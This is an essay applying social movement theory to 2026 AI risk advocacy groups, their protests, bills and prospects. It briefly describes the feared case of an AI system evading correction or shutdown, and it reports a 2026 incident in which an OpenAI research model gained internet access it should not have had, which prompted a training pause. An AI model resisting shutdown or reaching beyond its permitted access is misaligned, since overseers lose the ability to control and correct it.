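# How social movement research explains success and failure in AI risk advocacy

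## Who campaigns on AI risk, and how researchers study movements

AI risk advocacy is the organised effort to win rules or restraint because advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe, including humans losing control of it. A few years ago, the advocates were mostly researchers and policy specialists, who talked to one another, to the companies and to officials. By late 2026, advocacy also included street marches, advertising, a lawsuit, a hunger strike and proposed bans in Washington and London. Social movement research is the part of sociology and political science that studies how such campaigns start and grow, and why some get what they ask for while others just as large and angry get nothing.

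### What the campaigners fear

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. They train their systems by having a program adjust itself on vast amounts of data, so nobody writes the system's aims or can identify them afterwards with much confidence. Campaigners fear that a system with unintended aims that was more capable than its overseers would evade their attempts to correct it or switch it off. They also worry that people would use very capable systems to make weapons or break into critical networks. Those who want limits on development, and not only on use, argue that later rules would be useless once people had lost control of AI, and that no company will stop while its rivals continue.

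Some of the people who warn about AI risk work at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow the improvement of its models. Both remarks date from September 2026 and appear in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a campaign page with quotations chosen for effect. Still, the remarks are harder to dismiss because both men stand to lose money from a slowdown. Leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House call such warnings doomerism that will slow innovation and cede ground to China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

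Campaigns to ban superintelligence define it differently. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have drafted *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which defines it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the campaign group ControlAI, sets a far higher bar by defining it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. A machine that only matched people at most mental work would fall under the bill but not under ControlAI's definition, so the two bans could require developers to stop at very different points.

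### From private access to public pressure

Insider strategy means seeking change through expertise, jobs and private access. For example, ControlAI's staff have briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. Outsider strategy means seeking change through public pressure, such as protest and voting. On 20 October 2026, about two dozen people stood with placards outside OpenAI's San Francisco office as part of a nationwide walkout (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). A group can use both strategies. ControlAI also helps tens of thousands of people write to their representatives, and partly credits those messages for its support among British lawmakers.

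For years, people worried about AI mostly followed the insider route, taking jobs in the laboratories or working with research centres and think tanks. Later, some joined the institutes that governments set up to test AI models. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) adds that they were cautious about campaigning because they wanted people to take them seriously.

The change began in 2023 with documents that insiders wrote. In March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The letter inspired a Dutch entrepreneur, Joep Meindertsma, to found PauseAI that year. ControlAI also started in 2023 and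 hired a blimp to fly over that autumn's AI Safety Summit, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Street protests were tiny then. Foot, in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, traced PauseAI's London demonstrations back to one with two men at King's Cross.

In 2024 a handful of activists who wanted to break the law founded Stop AI, and that October they announced a sit-in at the entrance of OpenAI's office. In 2025 a writer from Social Change Lab, a research group that studies how movements grow, surveyed the scene for Waging Nonviolence and concluded that resistance to AI was still scattered and local, and that an AI safety movement had yet to emerge. In June 2025, PauseAI expected a little over a hundred people at a protest near Google DeepMind.

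Protest attendance rose in 2026 from a low base. In February, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. In San Francisco, a group called Stop the AI Race marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and its organiser Michaël Trazzi claimed the American record, Futurism reported. Both claims come from the organisers, and they reflect the small size of earlier protests as much as the size of these.

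Campaigns on AI risk gained money and political allies faster than they gained protesters. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute began an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five American states. On 3 September Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Later that month more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to try to freeze development of the most advanced models (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*).

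On 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. His protest was unusual among AI safety advocates. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, found a gap between how urgent they say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

### The main groups and what they ask for

The Future of Life Institute dates from 2014 and has staff in the United States and Europe. It wants a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. It is good at bringing together unlikely allies. The initial signatories listed in its *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national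 security adviser Susan Rice. It campaigns lawfully through statements, adverts and lobbying.

The Center for AI Safety asks governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It avoids lawbreaking and people who talk carelessly about it. Transformer reports that the center hired the podcast host John Sherman to run public engagement in 2025, then parted with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the proper response to the danger.

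Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a student organisation in 2020. It campaigns through legislatures and courts for specific laws, such as requirements that large developers publish safety plans and protections for whistleblowers, more than for a general halt to AI development.

ControlAI grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up, and wants governments to ban superintelligent AI worldwide. It relies on briefings, media work and letters from constituents, and organises no demonstrations. It says more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign.

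PauseAI is an international federation of volunteer chapters. It asks for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general-purpose AI, which it hopes to secure through a binding treaty. It holds lawful protests, and Stop AI says it was founded because PauseAI's leaders refused to let its eventual founders take illegal direct action. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI calls violence fundamentally unacceptable and commits itself to democratic means.

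PauseAI US makes the same basic demand as PauseAI but is a separate organisation, led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. It has publicly committed to non-violence and to following the law. Outsiders often treat the two groups as one because they share a name, so either can be held responsible for the other's conduct.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI, which it also calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its founding proposal describes it as a non-violent civil resistance organisation, so its methods include breaking the law but exclude violence. An organiser wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that the group refuses to work with any activist who has other plans. Police have since arrested members for blocking OpenAI's doors, and in November 2025 the group disowned a senior member whom it accused of renouncing non-violence.

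Irreplaceable launched in August 2026. Its founders came from climate activism, civil rights organisations and national labour unions. It sums up its demands as a say, a stake and a slowdown: public control over how and where AI is used, an economy that shares the gains, and a stop to systems that pose existential risks. Its timetable, *Our Plan*, runs from recruiting members in 2026, through the 2028 elections, to binding federal rules by 1 January 2030. All the steps are lawful, such as votes and crowded town halls, and the plan takes no position on civil disobedience.

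Pull the Plug is a British group founded at the end of 2025 by Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. It wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which juries of ordinary people hear from experts and make decisions that bind ministers. Pull the Plug calls itself non-violent, which is a narrower promise than PauseAI US makes, since a peaceful sit-in can be a crime. It mostly objects to present harms such as surveillance, misinformation and data centres. Strictly speaking, that makes it more an ally of AI risk advocacy than an example of it, which is why its partnership with PauseAI on the February march was news.

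### How researchers study movements

Campaigners already argue from precedent. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, looked for lessons on taming AI in the nuclear freeze movement, which pressed the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals in the 1980s. But readers can draw almost any lesson from a single precedent. One might decide that the size of the marches mattered, another the friendly members of Congress, and another the state of relations with Moscow. Researchers have four main ways to work out which factors mattered, each with a characteristic weakness.

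In a case study, a researcher reconstructs one campaign in detail from archives, interviews and press reports. This can establish the order of events, for example that a minister had changed her mind before the march that was later credited with persuading her. But the campaigns studied are not a representative sample, because scholars tend to pick famous ones and those that collapsed early leave few records.

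Comparing countries lets researchers study the same issue in different political settings. Nuclear power suits this method because many rich democracies planned reactors in the same years, met opposition, and ended up with very different policies. If the protesters were similar but the outcomes differed, the cause was probably something about the countries. But countries differ in many ways at once, and there are too few of them to rule out every rival explanation.

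A time series study follows one place over many months or years. The researcher counts protests, usually from newspaper reports, and bills, hearings or laws, then tests whether protests tend to increase before legislative activity does, after controlling for factors such as public opinion and which party governs. London protests and parliamentary support for a ban both grew between 2023 and 2026, but AI systems also became far more capable in that period. That alone might have influenced both protesters and MPs, which is why such controls matter. Newspapers also miss small events, which is a problem for studying a movement whose first protest had two people.

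Survey experiments test cause and effect more directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, give each group a different description of a campaign (for example, peaceful or disruptive), and compare how much support each group expresses. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups must come from the description. The method cannot easily capture the effects of long exposure, such as a year of headlines, and people who voice support in a survey may never write a letter or change their vote.

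In this research, a *social movement* is a sustained, organised challenge to those in power by people who lack routine access to them. PauseAI clearly fits this definition. ControlAI fits it less well because its staff have briefed the British prime minister's office.

*Resource mobilization* is the theory that a movement's rise and success depend more on the money, people, organisation and standing it can gather than on how aggrieved people are. It gained ground in the 1970s, when sociologists pointed out that people nearly always have grievances but only sometimes form movements. *Political opportunity* refers to features of the setting that help or hinder a movement, such as open institutions, divided elites and allies in office. *Preemption*, where a higher level of government bars lower ones from making their own rules, can close off such an opportunity.

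Other terms describe the opponent's position. A company or government facing protest weighs its *concession cost* (what it loses by giving way) against its *disruption cost* (what it loses by letting the conflict go on). It may also choose a middle course such as *co-optation*, which means giving challengers access or recognition without giving them what they asked for. *Astroturf* is paid or staged activity that its sponsors present as spontaneous public support.

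*Salience* is how important the public thinks an issue is compared with others. It is distinct from which side people take, so a voter can favour strict AI rules but not consider them when voting. A *frame* is a campaign's account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what should be done. A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a danger, such as a nuclear reactor accident.

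The remaining terms describe relations among campaigners. A *coalition* is a set of organisations that act together for a shared demand while keeping their own identities. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles, brought together a loose coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The *radical flank effect* is the effect that a movement's more extreme groups have on support for its moderate ones. It is positive if Stop AI's sit-ins make PauseAI look reasonable to a wavering legislator, and negative if the legislator cannot tell the two groups apart and holds the sit-ins against PauseAI.

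## What counts as success, and how to tell what caused it

Whether Stop AI's sit-ins help or hurt PauseAI depends partly on what it would mean for PauseAI to succeed. A worldwide treaty would obviously count. A meeting with a minister, a law much weaker than campaigners wanted, or a company's decision to stop training a model for its own reasons is harder to judge. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson proposed the measures that most later researchers have used or argued with.

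### Gamson's two measures

Gamson looked for two things in the history of each group he studied. The first was acceptance, which meant that the group's opponents came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". The second was new advantages, which meant that the people the group claimed to speak for gained something it had sought, during the campaign or in its aftermath. A group can get either, both or neither, so there are four possible outcomes, which Giugni (1994) lists under Gamson's names in *The outcomes of social movements*.

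| | Opponents accept the group | Opponents do not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **New advantages** | Full response | Preemption |
| **No new advantages** | Co-optation | Collapse |

In Gamson's terms, a union that gets both recognition and a pay rise has won a full response. If the employer raises wages but refuses to meet the union, that is preemption (unrelated to preemption between levels of government). If the union gets a seat on a works committee but no pay rise, that is co-optation.

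ControlAI's staff have briefed the British prime minister's office, which is a form of acceptance, but the government has said that a ban on superintelligence is not the right approach. If the campaign ended today, it would go in the scheme's co-optation cell. That cell records only what each side got, so it would also include a campaign whose target listened honestly and disagreed, even though "co-optation" suggests cunning.

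Gamson picked 53 groups at random from the hundreds of American organisations that challenged someone powerful between 1800 and 1945. Random selection matters because it brings in groups that nobody remembers. Of the 53, 49% won most or all of the new advantages they sought, according to Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*

Protest groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed, according to *The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley, 1979), which reanalysed Gamson's data with methods that weigh several factors at once. No other factor mattered as much in its analysis. In Fuller's example from American labour history, unions that asked employers for concessions had some success, while early labour groups that wanted workers to take over the companies did not.

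It is unclear whether a campaign against superintelligence counts as displacing. PauseAI's temporary halt would leave every company in business, selling the models it already has. Stop AI's permanent ban would also leave them in business, but it would forbid what OpenAI says it exists to build. If displacing groups lose because their targets resist as hard as they can, the executives' view of a demand matters more than the campaigners' description of it.

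Gamson also found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and that centralised, bureaucratic groups did better than loose or divided ones. Groups that used violence won more often, and groups that suffered it won less often. The finding on violence is only a correlation across a few dozen cases, and groups that were already winning may have felt freer to fight. Steedly and Foley found that knowing whether a group had used violence added little to their predictions. In Italy between 1878 and 1903, violent strikes succeeded less often than peaceful ones, although a study of French strikes found the opposite.

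Critics mostly attacked Gamson's method. He compared groups on one characteristic at a time, so a trait could look important merely because it often occurred alongside another. Trade unions made up a large part of his sample, and one group's victory may have helped the next. Several reanalyses broadly upheld his findings, though Jack Goldstone's found that organisation and tactics made no difference and that groups won when the whole country was in crisis.

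### Agenda, law, enforcement and lasting power

Gamson's measures work best for a group with one clear goal, such as winning the vote. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) points out that a group with sweeping goals can miss its target and still win a great deal. The Townsend Plan, a movement of older Americans that quickly gained almost a million members in 1934, demanded pensions of $200 a month. It never got them, and opponents used the figure to turn the public against the movement's own, more modest bill. But the movement still left many pensioners better off, because legislators it had endorsed went on to increase spending on old-age programmes.

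People can also gain without a movement's help. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from affirmative action rules that the US Labor Department wrote, although the organisations representing them had done little to get those rules. Campaigners can do worse than fail if they provoke repression or a backlash.

To keep track of partial results, Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into four stages: getting the issue onto the agenda, settling the content of a bill, passing it, and putting it into effect. Researchers have found that protest has the most influence at the agenda stage, but gains there may not lead to results later. The superintelligence bill by Sanders and Casar has been written, but Congress has not passed it. A law requiring AI developers to publish safety plans could pass Congress and still change little if no official had the staff to read the plans.

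Amenta and colleagues rank gaining lasting power above winning any single law. A group that wins the vote, for example, gets more out of every later campaign. On a smaller scale, American laws against job discrimination gave the civil rights movement legal remedies and a federal commission that added to its resources and standing. The federal regulator in Sanders's bill and the citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug wants could be gains of this kind, because both would give outsiders influence over later decisions about AI. A six-month pause would not be such a gain unless campaigners used it to build something lasting.

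### Why causes are hard to establish

To credit campaigners with a gain, a researcher has to show that it would not have happened without them. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, illustrates the difficulty with the fall of communism in East Germany. In January 1989 an anniversary commemoration in Leipzig drew 150 to 200 people. From mid-October the Monday marches drew between 110,000 and 450,000, and the regime fell. But Mikhail Gorbachev was reforming the Soviet Union in the same period, and the alliance between communist states was weakening. Without those changes the marches might not have grown so large or succeeded. Events like these can produce both the protest and the concession. Causation can also run the other way, when people join a campaign because they can see that it is about to win.

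Even when a company gives in soon after a boycott, some doubt remains about whether the boycott was the cause. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea, and Greenpeace called for a boycott. Sales fell, especially in Germany, and Shell dropped the plan within weeks. Giugni notes that nobody can rule out in advance that a third party, such as a politician, changed the company's mind.

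Scholars' preference for famous campaigns also makes movements in general look more influential than they are. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles from leading sociology journals, most of them published between 2001 and 2009, covering 54 movements or movement organisations. In 50 of the 54 cases, researchers found at least one positive link between a movement's activity and a political result. But 31 of the cases concerned American labour, black civil rights, feminism, nativism or environmentalism, which are among the six movements that the *New York Times* covered most in the twentieth century. Researchers found weak influence or none in only 3 of the 24 analyses of labour, black civil rights and feminism, compared with weak, no or negative influence in 13 of the 30 analyses of other movements.

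In 47 of the 50 positive results, the size of the movement's effect depended on another factor, most often which party held power.

### Giugni's test of three American movements

To get round some of these problems, Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, followed the American ecology, anti-nuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995. He counted the protests reported each year in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times*, then tested whether protest in one year predicted a percentage change in policy the next. He measured ecology policy by the share of federal and state spending that went on environmental protection. For the anti-nuclear movement he used nuclear power's share of electricity production and the number of construction permits for new plants, and for the peace movement he used defence's share of federal spending.

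Giugni found that protest alone did not predict the policy changes protesters wanted. He also did not find that protest worked indirectly, by first winning over politicians or the public, who then changed policy. Protest was associated with policy change in the desired direction only when it coincided with sympathetic politicians or favourable public opinion, and only for the ecology and anti-nuclear movements. He found no such association for the peace movement in any version of the test. He repeated the analysis with donations from movement-linked political committees and with membership numbers, and neither had a detectable effect on policy.

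The data are too thin to show that marching is useless. Each test uses at most 20 yearly observations, and none controls for outside influences. The finding that protest works in combination is also fragile. Of the 25 coefficients Giugni reports for joint effects, six are statistically significant at a lenient 10% threshold, one of them in the wrong direction. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results.

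Giugni argues that leaving out controls makes his sceptical conclusion safer, since controls usually shrink an effect, but that does not hold for the peace movement. Defence spending rose faster after years of heavy peace protest. Ronald Reagan's military build-up may explain this, since Giugni's own history of the period suggests that it helped to provoke the protests. If the build-up increased both protest and spending, it would hide any restraint that the protesters achieved. We cannot tell from the figures whether spending would have risen even more without them.

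### What movement scholars say

Another way to pool the evidence is to survey people who study movements. Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) reports the views of 120 academics on why movements succeed. Among tactics, they rated the strategic use of non-violent disruption highest, and 69% called it very or quite important. Among organisational factors, they rated the ability to mobilise and grow quickly in response to outside events highest and decentralised decision-making lowest. They most often blamed failure on infighting, closely followed by a lack of clear political objectives.

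The warning about infighting agrees with Gamson, but it is hardly independent of him, since most scholars in this field have read him. The choice of respondents may also have biased the answers. Social Change Lab, which ran the survey with Apollo, listed about 100 academics whose papers it thought good or who edited leading journals, and asked those who replied to pass the survey on to colleagues. The experts' advice also depends on the issue. For causes with high public awareness and support, such as climate change, 69% thought disruption was effective, compared with only 30% for causes with high awareness but little support.

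### Three hard cases

The Nuclear Freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Its protests peaked in June 1982, when an estimated one million people demonstrated in New York. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of a freeze, but the Senate did not, and both countries kept building weapons. Giugni writes that politicians soon co-opted the campaign and that the protests faded as fast as they had grown. By Gamson's measures, the Freeze won a good deal of acceptance but none of the new advantages it asked for.

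Fuller, who draws on the sociologist David Meyer, gives the campaign more credit. On this account, it forced Reagan to soften his talk of fighting and winning a nuclear war and strengthened supporters of arms control in Congress, which eventually led to the first Soviet-American agreement to reduce nuclear arms. Reagan and Gorbachev signed that treaty in 1987, several years after the largest marches. The campaign's defenders have to show that it changed Reagan's language, that pressure from Congress moved the American negotiators, and that the Soviet Union would not have agreed anyway under Gorbachev. All of this may be true, but the size of the New York crowd is not evidence for any of it.

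Meyer (1993) observed in *Peace Protest and Policy* that protest against American nuclear weapons rose and fell enormously over four decades, while the policy stayed relatively stable. The policy could still have been stable because protest prevented increases. But the nuclear freeze campaign does not seem to have won its supporters much lasting power. Meyer has since written that, most of the time, experts inside and outside government run nuclear weapons policy, and committed peace activists fail to interest a wider public.

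The outcome of the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 is easier to judge. The letter asked for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, before the six months were up.

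The letter did better at the agenda stage, making headlines around the world. But ChatGPT had come out only four months earlier, and officials were already paying attention to AI. To separate the letter's effect from the products' effect, a historian would need the kind of proof Amenta and colleagues ask for: documents or testimony showing that the campaign changed leaders' plans, a bill's content, legislators' votes, or how officials carried out a law. The letter also inspired PauseAI, and this effect is better documented. Gamson's measures don't count it, because a new organisation is neither acceptance by an opponent nor a benefit to the public, though it may lead to both.

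OpenAI's pauses in 2026 present the opposite problem, a gain without a clear campaign victory. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

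Critics had long demanded that laboratories stop training their strongest models, and in this case one did. In Gamson's scheme that looks like new advantages without acceptance, but a movement can only claim the gain if it helped to bring it about. Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, 17 days before the second pause, and a study that checked only the order of events would count this in the movement's favour. The incident is a simpler explanation, since a company whose model has got onto the internet when it should not have has reason to stop whether or not anyone is protesting. Campaigners may still have played some part, perhaps by making a pause a familiar remedy or by making it harder to continue. Internal messages could show whether they did, and so could a comparison with another laboratory that had a similar incident but faced less public pressure.

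OpenAI also did much less than critics had asked for. The longer stoppage lasted two weeks and covered only some training. OpenAI alone decided when to resume, and it can loosen the new containment rules on its own.

### Carrying a lesson from one movement to another

Campaigners rarely have time to sift evidence like this, so they reason by analogy. A tactic worked for an earlier movement, AI risk advocacy is like that movement, and so the tactic will work for AI. Written out in full, the argument needs these premises:

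1. The earlier movement succeeded, by a measure that AI campaigners also care about.
2. The tactic helped to cause the success.
3. It did so under certain conditions, which someone can name.
4. Those conditions also hold for AI.
5. AI campaigners can use the tactic on the necessary scale, and their opponents have not learned to blunt it.

Even if all five are true, the conclusion should be that the tactic will probably help.

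Whether the nuclear freeze campaign is evidence that mass marches will win an AI treaty depends on what counts as success. The campaign did not win a freeze. The 1987 INF Treaty was a real success, but anyone who cites it has to prove that the marches caused it.

People most often leave out the conditions under which a tactic worked. Fuller recounts that successful American homeless organisations either used disruption and had allies on the city council, or avoided disruption in cities that already had an agency dealing with homelessness. An activist who had seen only one of these kinds of city would have drawn the wrong lesson for the other. Tactics also lose force when opponents adapt. Segregationists learned to counter the civil rights movement's bus boycotts in court and by harassment, and the movement stalled until the sit-ins of 1960. After the protests of that decade, towns began issuing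 permits for marches, which made them legal and much less disruptive.

How well an earlier case applies to AI depends on which conditions mattered in it, and several that probably did are different for AI. Few people can say that an AI system beyond human control has injured them. Residents of Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood built on a toxic waste dump, had direct evidence of the danger, and people in that position keep campaigning after reporters leave. AI risk advocates mostly ask people to act on a forecast. AI products have already harmed people, but rarely through loss of human control, so the victims may want different remedies from the ones these advocates seek. The nuclear disarmament movement is a closer match, although it could call on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

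Many of the experts who best understand the danger work for the companies that campaigners want to restrain. Campaigners who rely on independent scientists to contradict the industry therefore have fewer people to draw on, although insiders such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic have spoken out.

Tobacco executives denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, and campaigners hurt them badly by publicising internal documents that showed they knew better. That tactic depends on a denial, but Sam Altman backed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Dario Amodei has written that the industry must slow down. Executives like them can invite campaigners in, agree that the danger is real, and carry on building. Acceptance, Gamson's first measure of success, therefore reveals much less about an AI company than it did about an employer who refused to be in the same room as a union.

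American women organised for more than 70 years before the Constitution guaranteed them the vote. If Hubinger's fears for the next decade are right, AI campaigners don't have that long. Irreplaceable's plan to win binding federal rules by 2030 is fast by historical standards, but it relies on elections. Amenta and colleagues found little research on how movements gain influence through elections, because most scholars had looked for quick reactions to protest.

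Rivalry with China makes a pause in AI development look more like arms control than pollution control. Of the three movements he studied, Giugni expected the peace movement to have the hardest task, because foreign policy depends on what other governments do and affects what a state considers its core interests. Amenta and colleagues also list military matters, and policies with a great deal of money or power at stake, among those that movements find very difficult to influence. A treaty on superintelligence may well fall into both categories. Encode's demands don't need China's agreement, because the United States can make developers publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers on its own. Lessons from environmental campaigns may therefore apply to Encode's proposals but not to PauseAI's treaty.

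## Resources: money, members and expert standing

PauseAI and Encode can apply the lessons of earlier movements only if they survive long enough. Da Rui and Fournes appealed for donations around June 2026 in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. At the time, PauseAI had enough money to last until October. Resource mobilization theorists would give more weight to how long PauseAI's money will last than to a poll of how many people share its fears.

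### Why resources might matter more than grievances

In the early 1970s the leading American accounts of social movements started from discontent. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted them because several studies had found little or no link between how deprived people were and whether they protested. Their alternative amounts to this argument:

1. Every society contains enough discontent to supply a movement with ordinary supporters.
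2. Discontented people often do nothing, because if a movement wins, those who stayed at home usually benefit as much as those who marched.
3. Somebody therefore has to gather money and labour and make it cheaper or more rewarding to take part, which requires at least a minimal organisation.
4. The money, labour and organisation available to a cause vary much more than the discontent behind it.

If all four are true, differences in resources explain most of why some causes have movements and others don't, and why some movements last.

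The second premise comes from the economist Mancur Olson. The first is a bold assumption, and McCarthy and Zald admitted that the sociologists whose wording they borrowed had called it extreme. They illustrate it with the campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. A lobbying group created by the trade union federation began to organise older people when the bill was already before Congress and the doctors' association was saying that they had no complaints about their care. Older people had needed money for medical bills all along, but they became a political force only when a group with resources organised them.

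The premise that grievances already exist holds less well for AI. People know without being told that they cannot pay a doctor, but few worried about losing control of AI until specialists explained why they should. McCarthy and Zald allowed that grievances may be "defined, created, and manipulated" by people who make a career of an issue. Opponents make a hostile version of this point when they accuse AI campaigners of astroturfing. If organisers have to create concern as well as channel it, they need even more resources than the theory suggests, and a surge of concern they did not produce could matter a great deal.

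PauseAI's leaders reason much as McCarthy and Zald did. Da Rui and Fournes write that around two hundred people apply to volunteer each month, and that newcomers arrive across the organisation faster than it can take them in, so it is short of money rather than willing people. They were asking for money when they wrote this, but a sceptical donor could check whether there is a backlog of volunteers.

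McCarthy and Zald also distinguished a movement's *adherents*, who agree with its goals, from its *constituents*, who give it time or money. *Conscience constituents* give this support but would not benefit directly if the movement succeeded, like the white liberals in the North who supported the civil rights movement in the South. McCarthy and Zald expected these supporters to become more important as societies grew richer, because people with more money to spare tend to have fewer complaints about their own lives.

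AI risk advocacy fits McCarthy and Zald's scheme awkwardly. A donor who thinks AI might kill everyone expects to benefit from preventing it, so strictly speaking she is not a conscience constituent, a supporter who doesn't stand to benefit directly. But everyone else would benefit too, so the temptation to let others pay is about as strong as it could be. She also lacks the ties that people with a common grievance often have through a workplace or a neighbourhood. McCarthy and Zald expected organisations that appeal mainly to conscience supporters to use few of them as workers and rely on professionals. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute are close to that type.

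PauseAI is trying to combine professionals with active members. Its national chapters share a mission and message but run their own affairs, and the international team can withdraw a chapter's licence to use the name. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff. This combination is hard to maintain. In a study of the John Birch Society, an American anti-communist group, Pamela Oliver and Mark Furman argued that activists are easiest to mobilise locally, while money is easiest to raise nationally (summarised in *Soc 924*, a sociologist's annotated reading list). They found that people who send money to head office may care little about local work, and local activists may resent sending money away.

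Bob Edwards and John McCarthy distinguished five kinds of resource. Material resources include money and offices. Human resources are people's labour and skills. Social-organisational resources are the networks and institutions that a campaign can work through, such as union branches. Cultural resources are know-how, such as how to run a meeting or brief a legislator. Moral resources are legitimacy and sympathy, which often come from outsiders who can withdraw them.

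A group can have some of the five resources and lack others. PauseAI has eager volunteers but has struggled to get the public backing of famous scientists. Fournes, its chief executive, says people like Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from its advocacy to protect a middle-ground position. Irreplaceable's founders, some of whom came from national unions, may find it easier to work through existing organisations than to recruit members one at a time.

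### Does organisation win?

A theory of why movements form does not necessarily explain why they win. Gamson thought one theory could explain both, because centralised, bureaucratic groups won more often in his sample. Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis attributed victory to national crises instead. On this account, a group's success depended on whether a war or depression came while it was still campaigning, rather than on how well it was run.

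Gamson rejected the reanalysis. Steedly and Foley, working from the same 53 groups, found that groups with many strong alliances did better than those without allies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a group's actions don't affect its success. However, allies may prefer to join a group that is already winning.

Organisation may still matter even if Goldstone is mostly right that crises decide who wins, because it helps a group last until a crisis comes. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides, summarises Suzanne Staggenborg's study of American abortion rights groups, in which groups with professional staff and formal rules were more stable in unfavourable conditions. Verta Taylor's research similarly found that a small, committed core kept the American women's movement going from 1945 until the 1960s, a period when many historians had assumed it was dead.

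Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that poor people win by causing disruption when elites are divided, and that building organisations weakens their ability to disrupt. Jenkins (1983), reviewing the field, agreed that disruption leads to success and does not require formal organisation, but denied that disruption and formal organisation are incompatible. The lecture slides summarise the later debate similarly, concluding that organisations do make movements less disruptive but also sometimes help them win.

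Money does not guarantee good organisation, so a movement's finances alone are a poor guide to its prospects. In the 1960s the United Farm Workers beat a rival union with more resources in the contest to organise California's farm workers. Marshall Ganz, who studied the contest, thought the United Farm Workers' leaders made better strategy because they were more motivated, better informed and quicker to learn.

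In 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation set off a week of intense interest in AI safety, a small test of whether AI campaigners were ready for a crisis. Fournes publicly asked people working in the field to drop everything and spend the next few days contacting journalists and politicians. He recommended doing this through existing organisations, but said they were short of capacity. Hiring and training staff takes months, so an organisation that starts when the public is already paying attention has probably started too late. This supports building capacity early, but it does not show that a better-staffed PauseAI would have persuaded any government.

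### How patrons steer movements

McCarthy and Zald suggested that money from foundations, churches and government helped produce the large mobilisations of the 1960s. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this in 1986 by comparing newspaper reports of black protest with records of funding for civil rights organisations. They found that the outside money followed the protest. Funding declined after 1973, once disruption had died down.

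This finding weakens the claim that outside money starts movements, but a movement's own resources may still help start it. Black churches and colleges supplied meeting places, leaders and networks long before the large foundations became involved.

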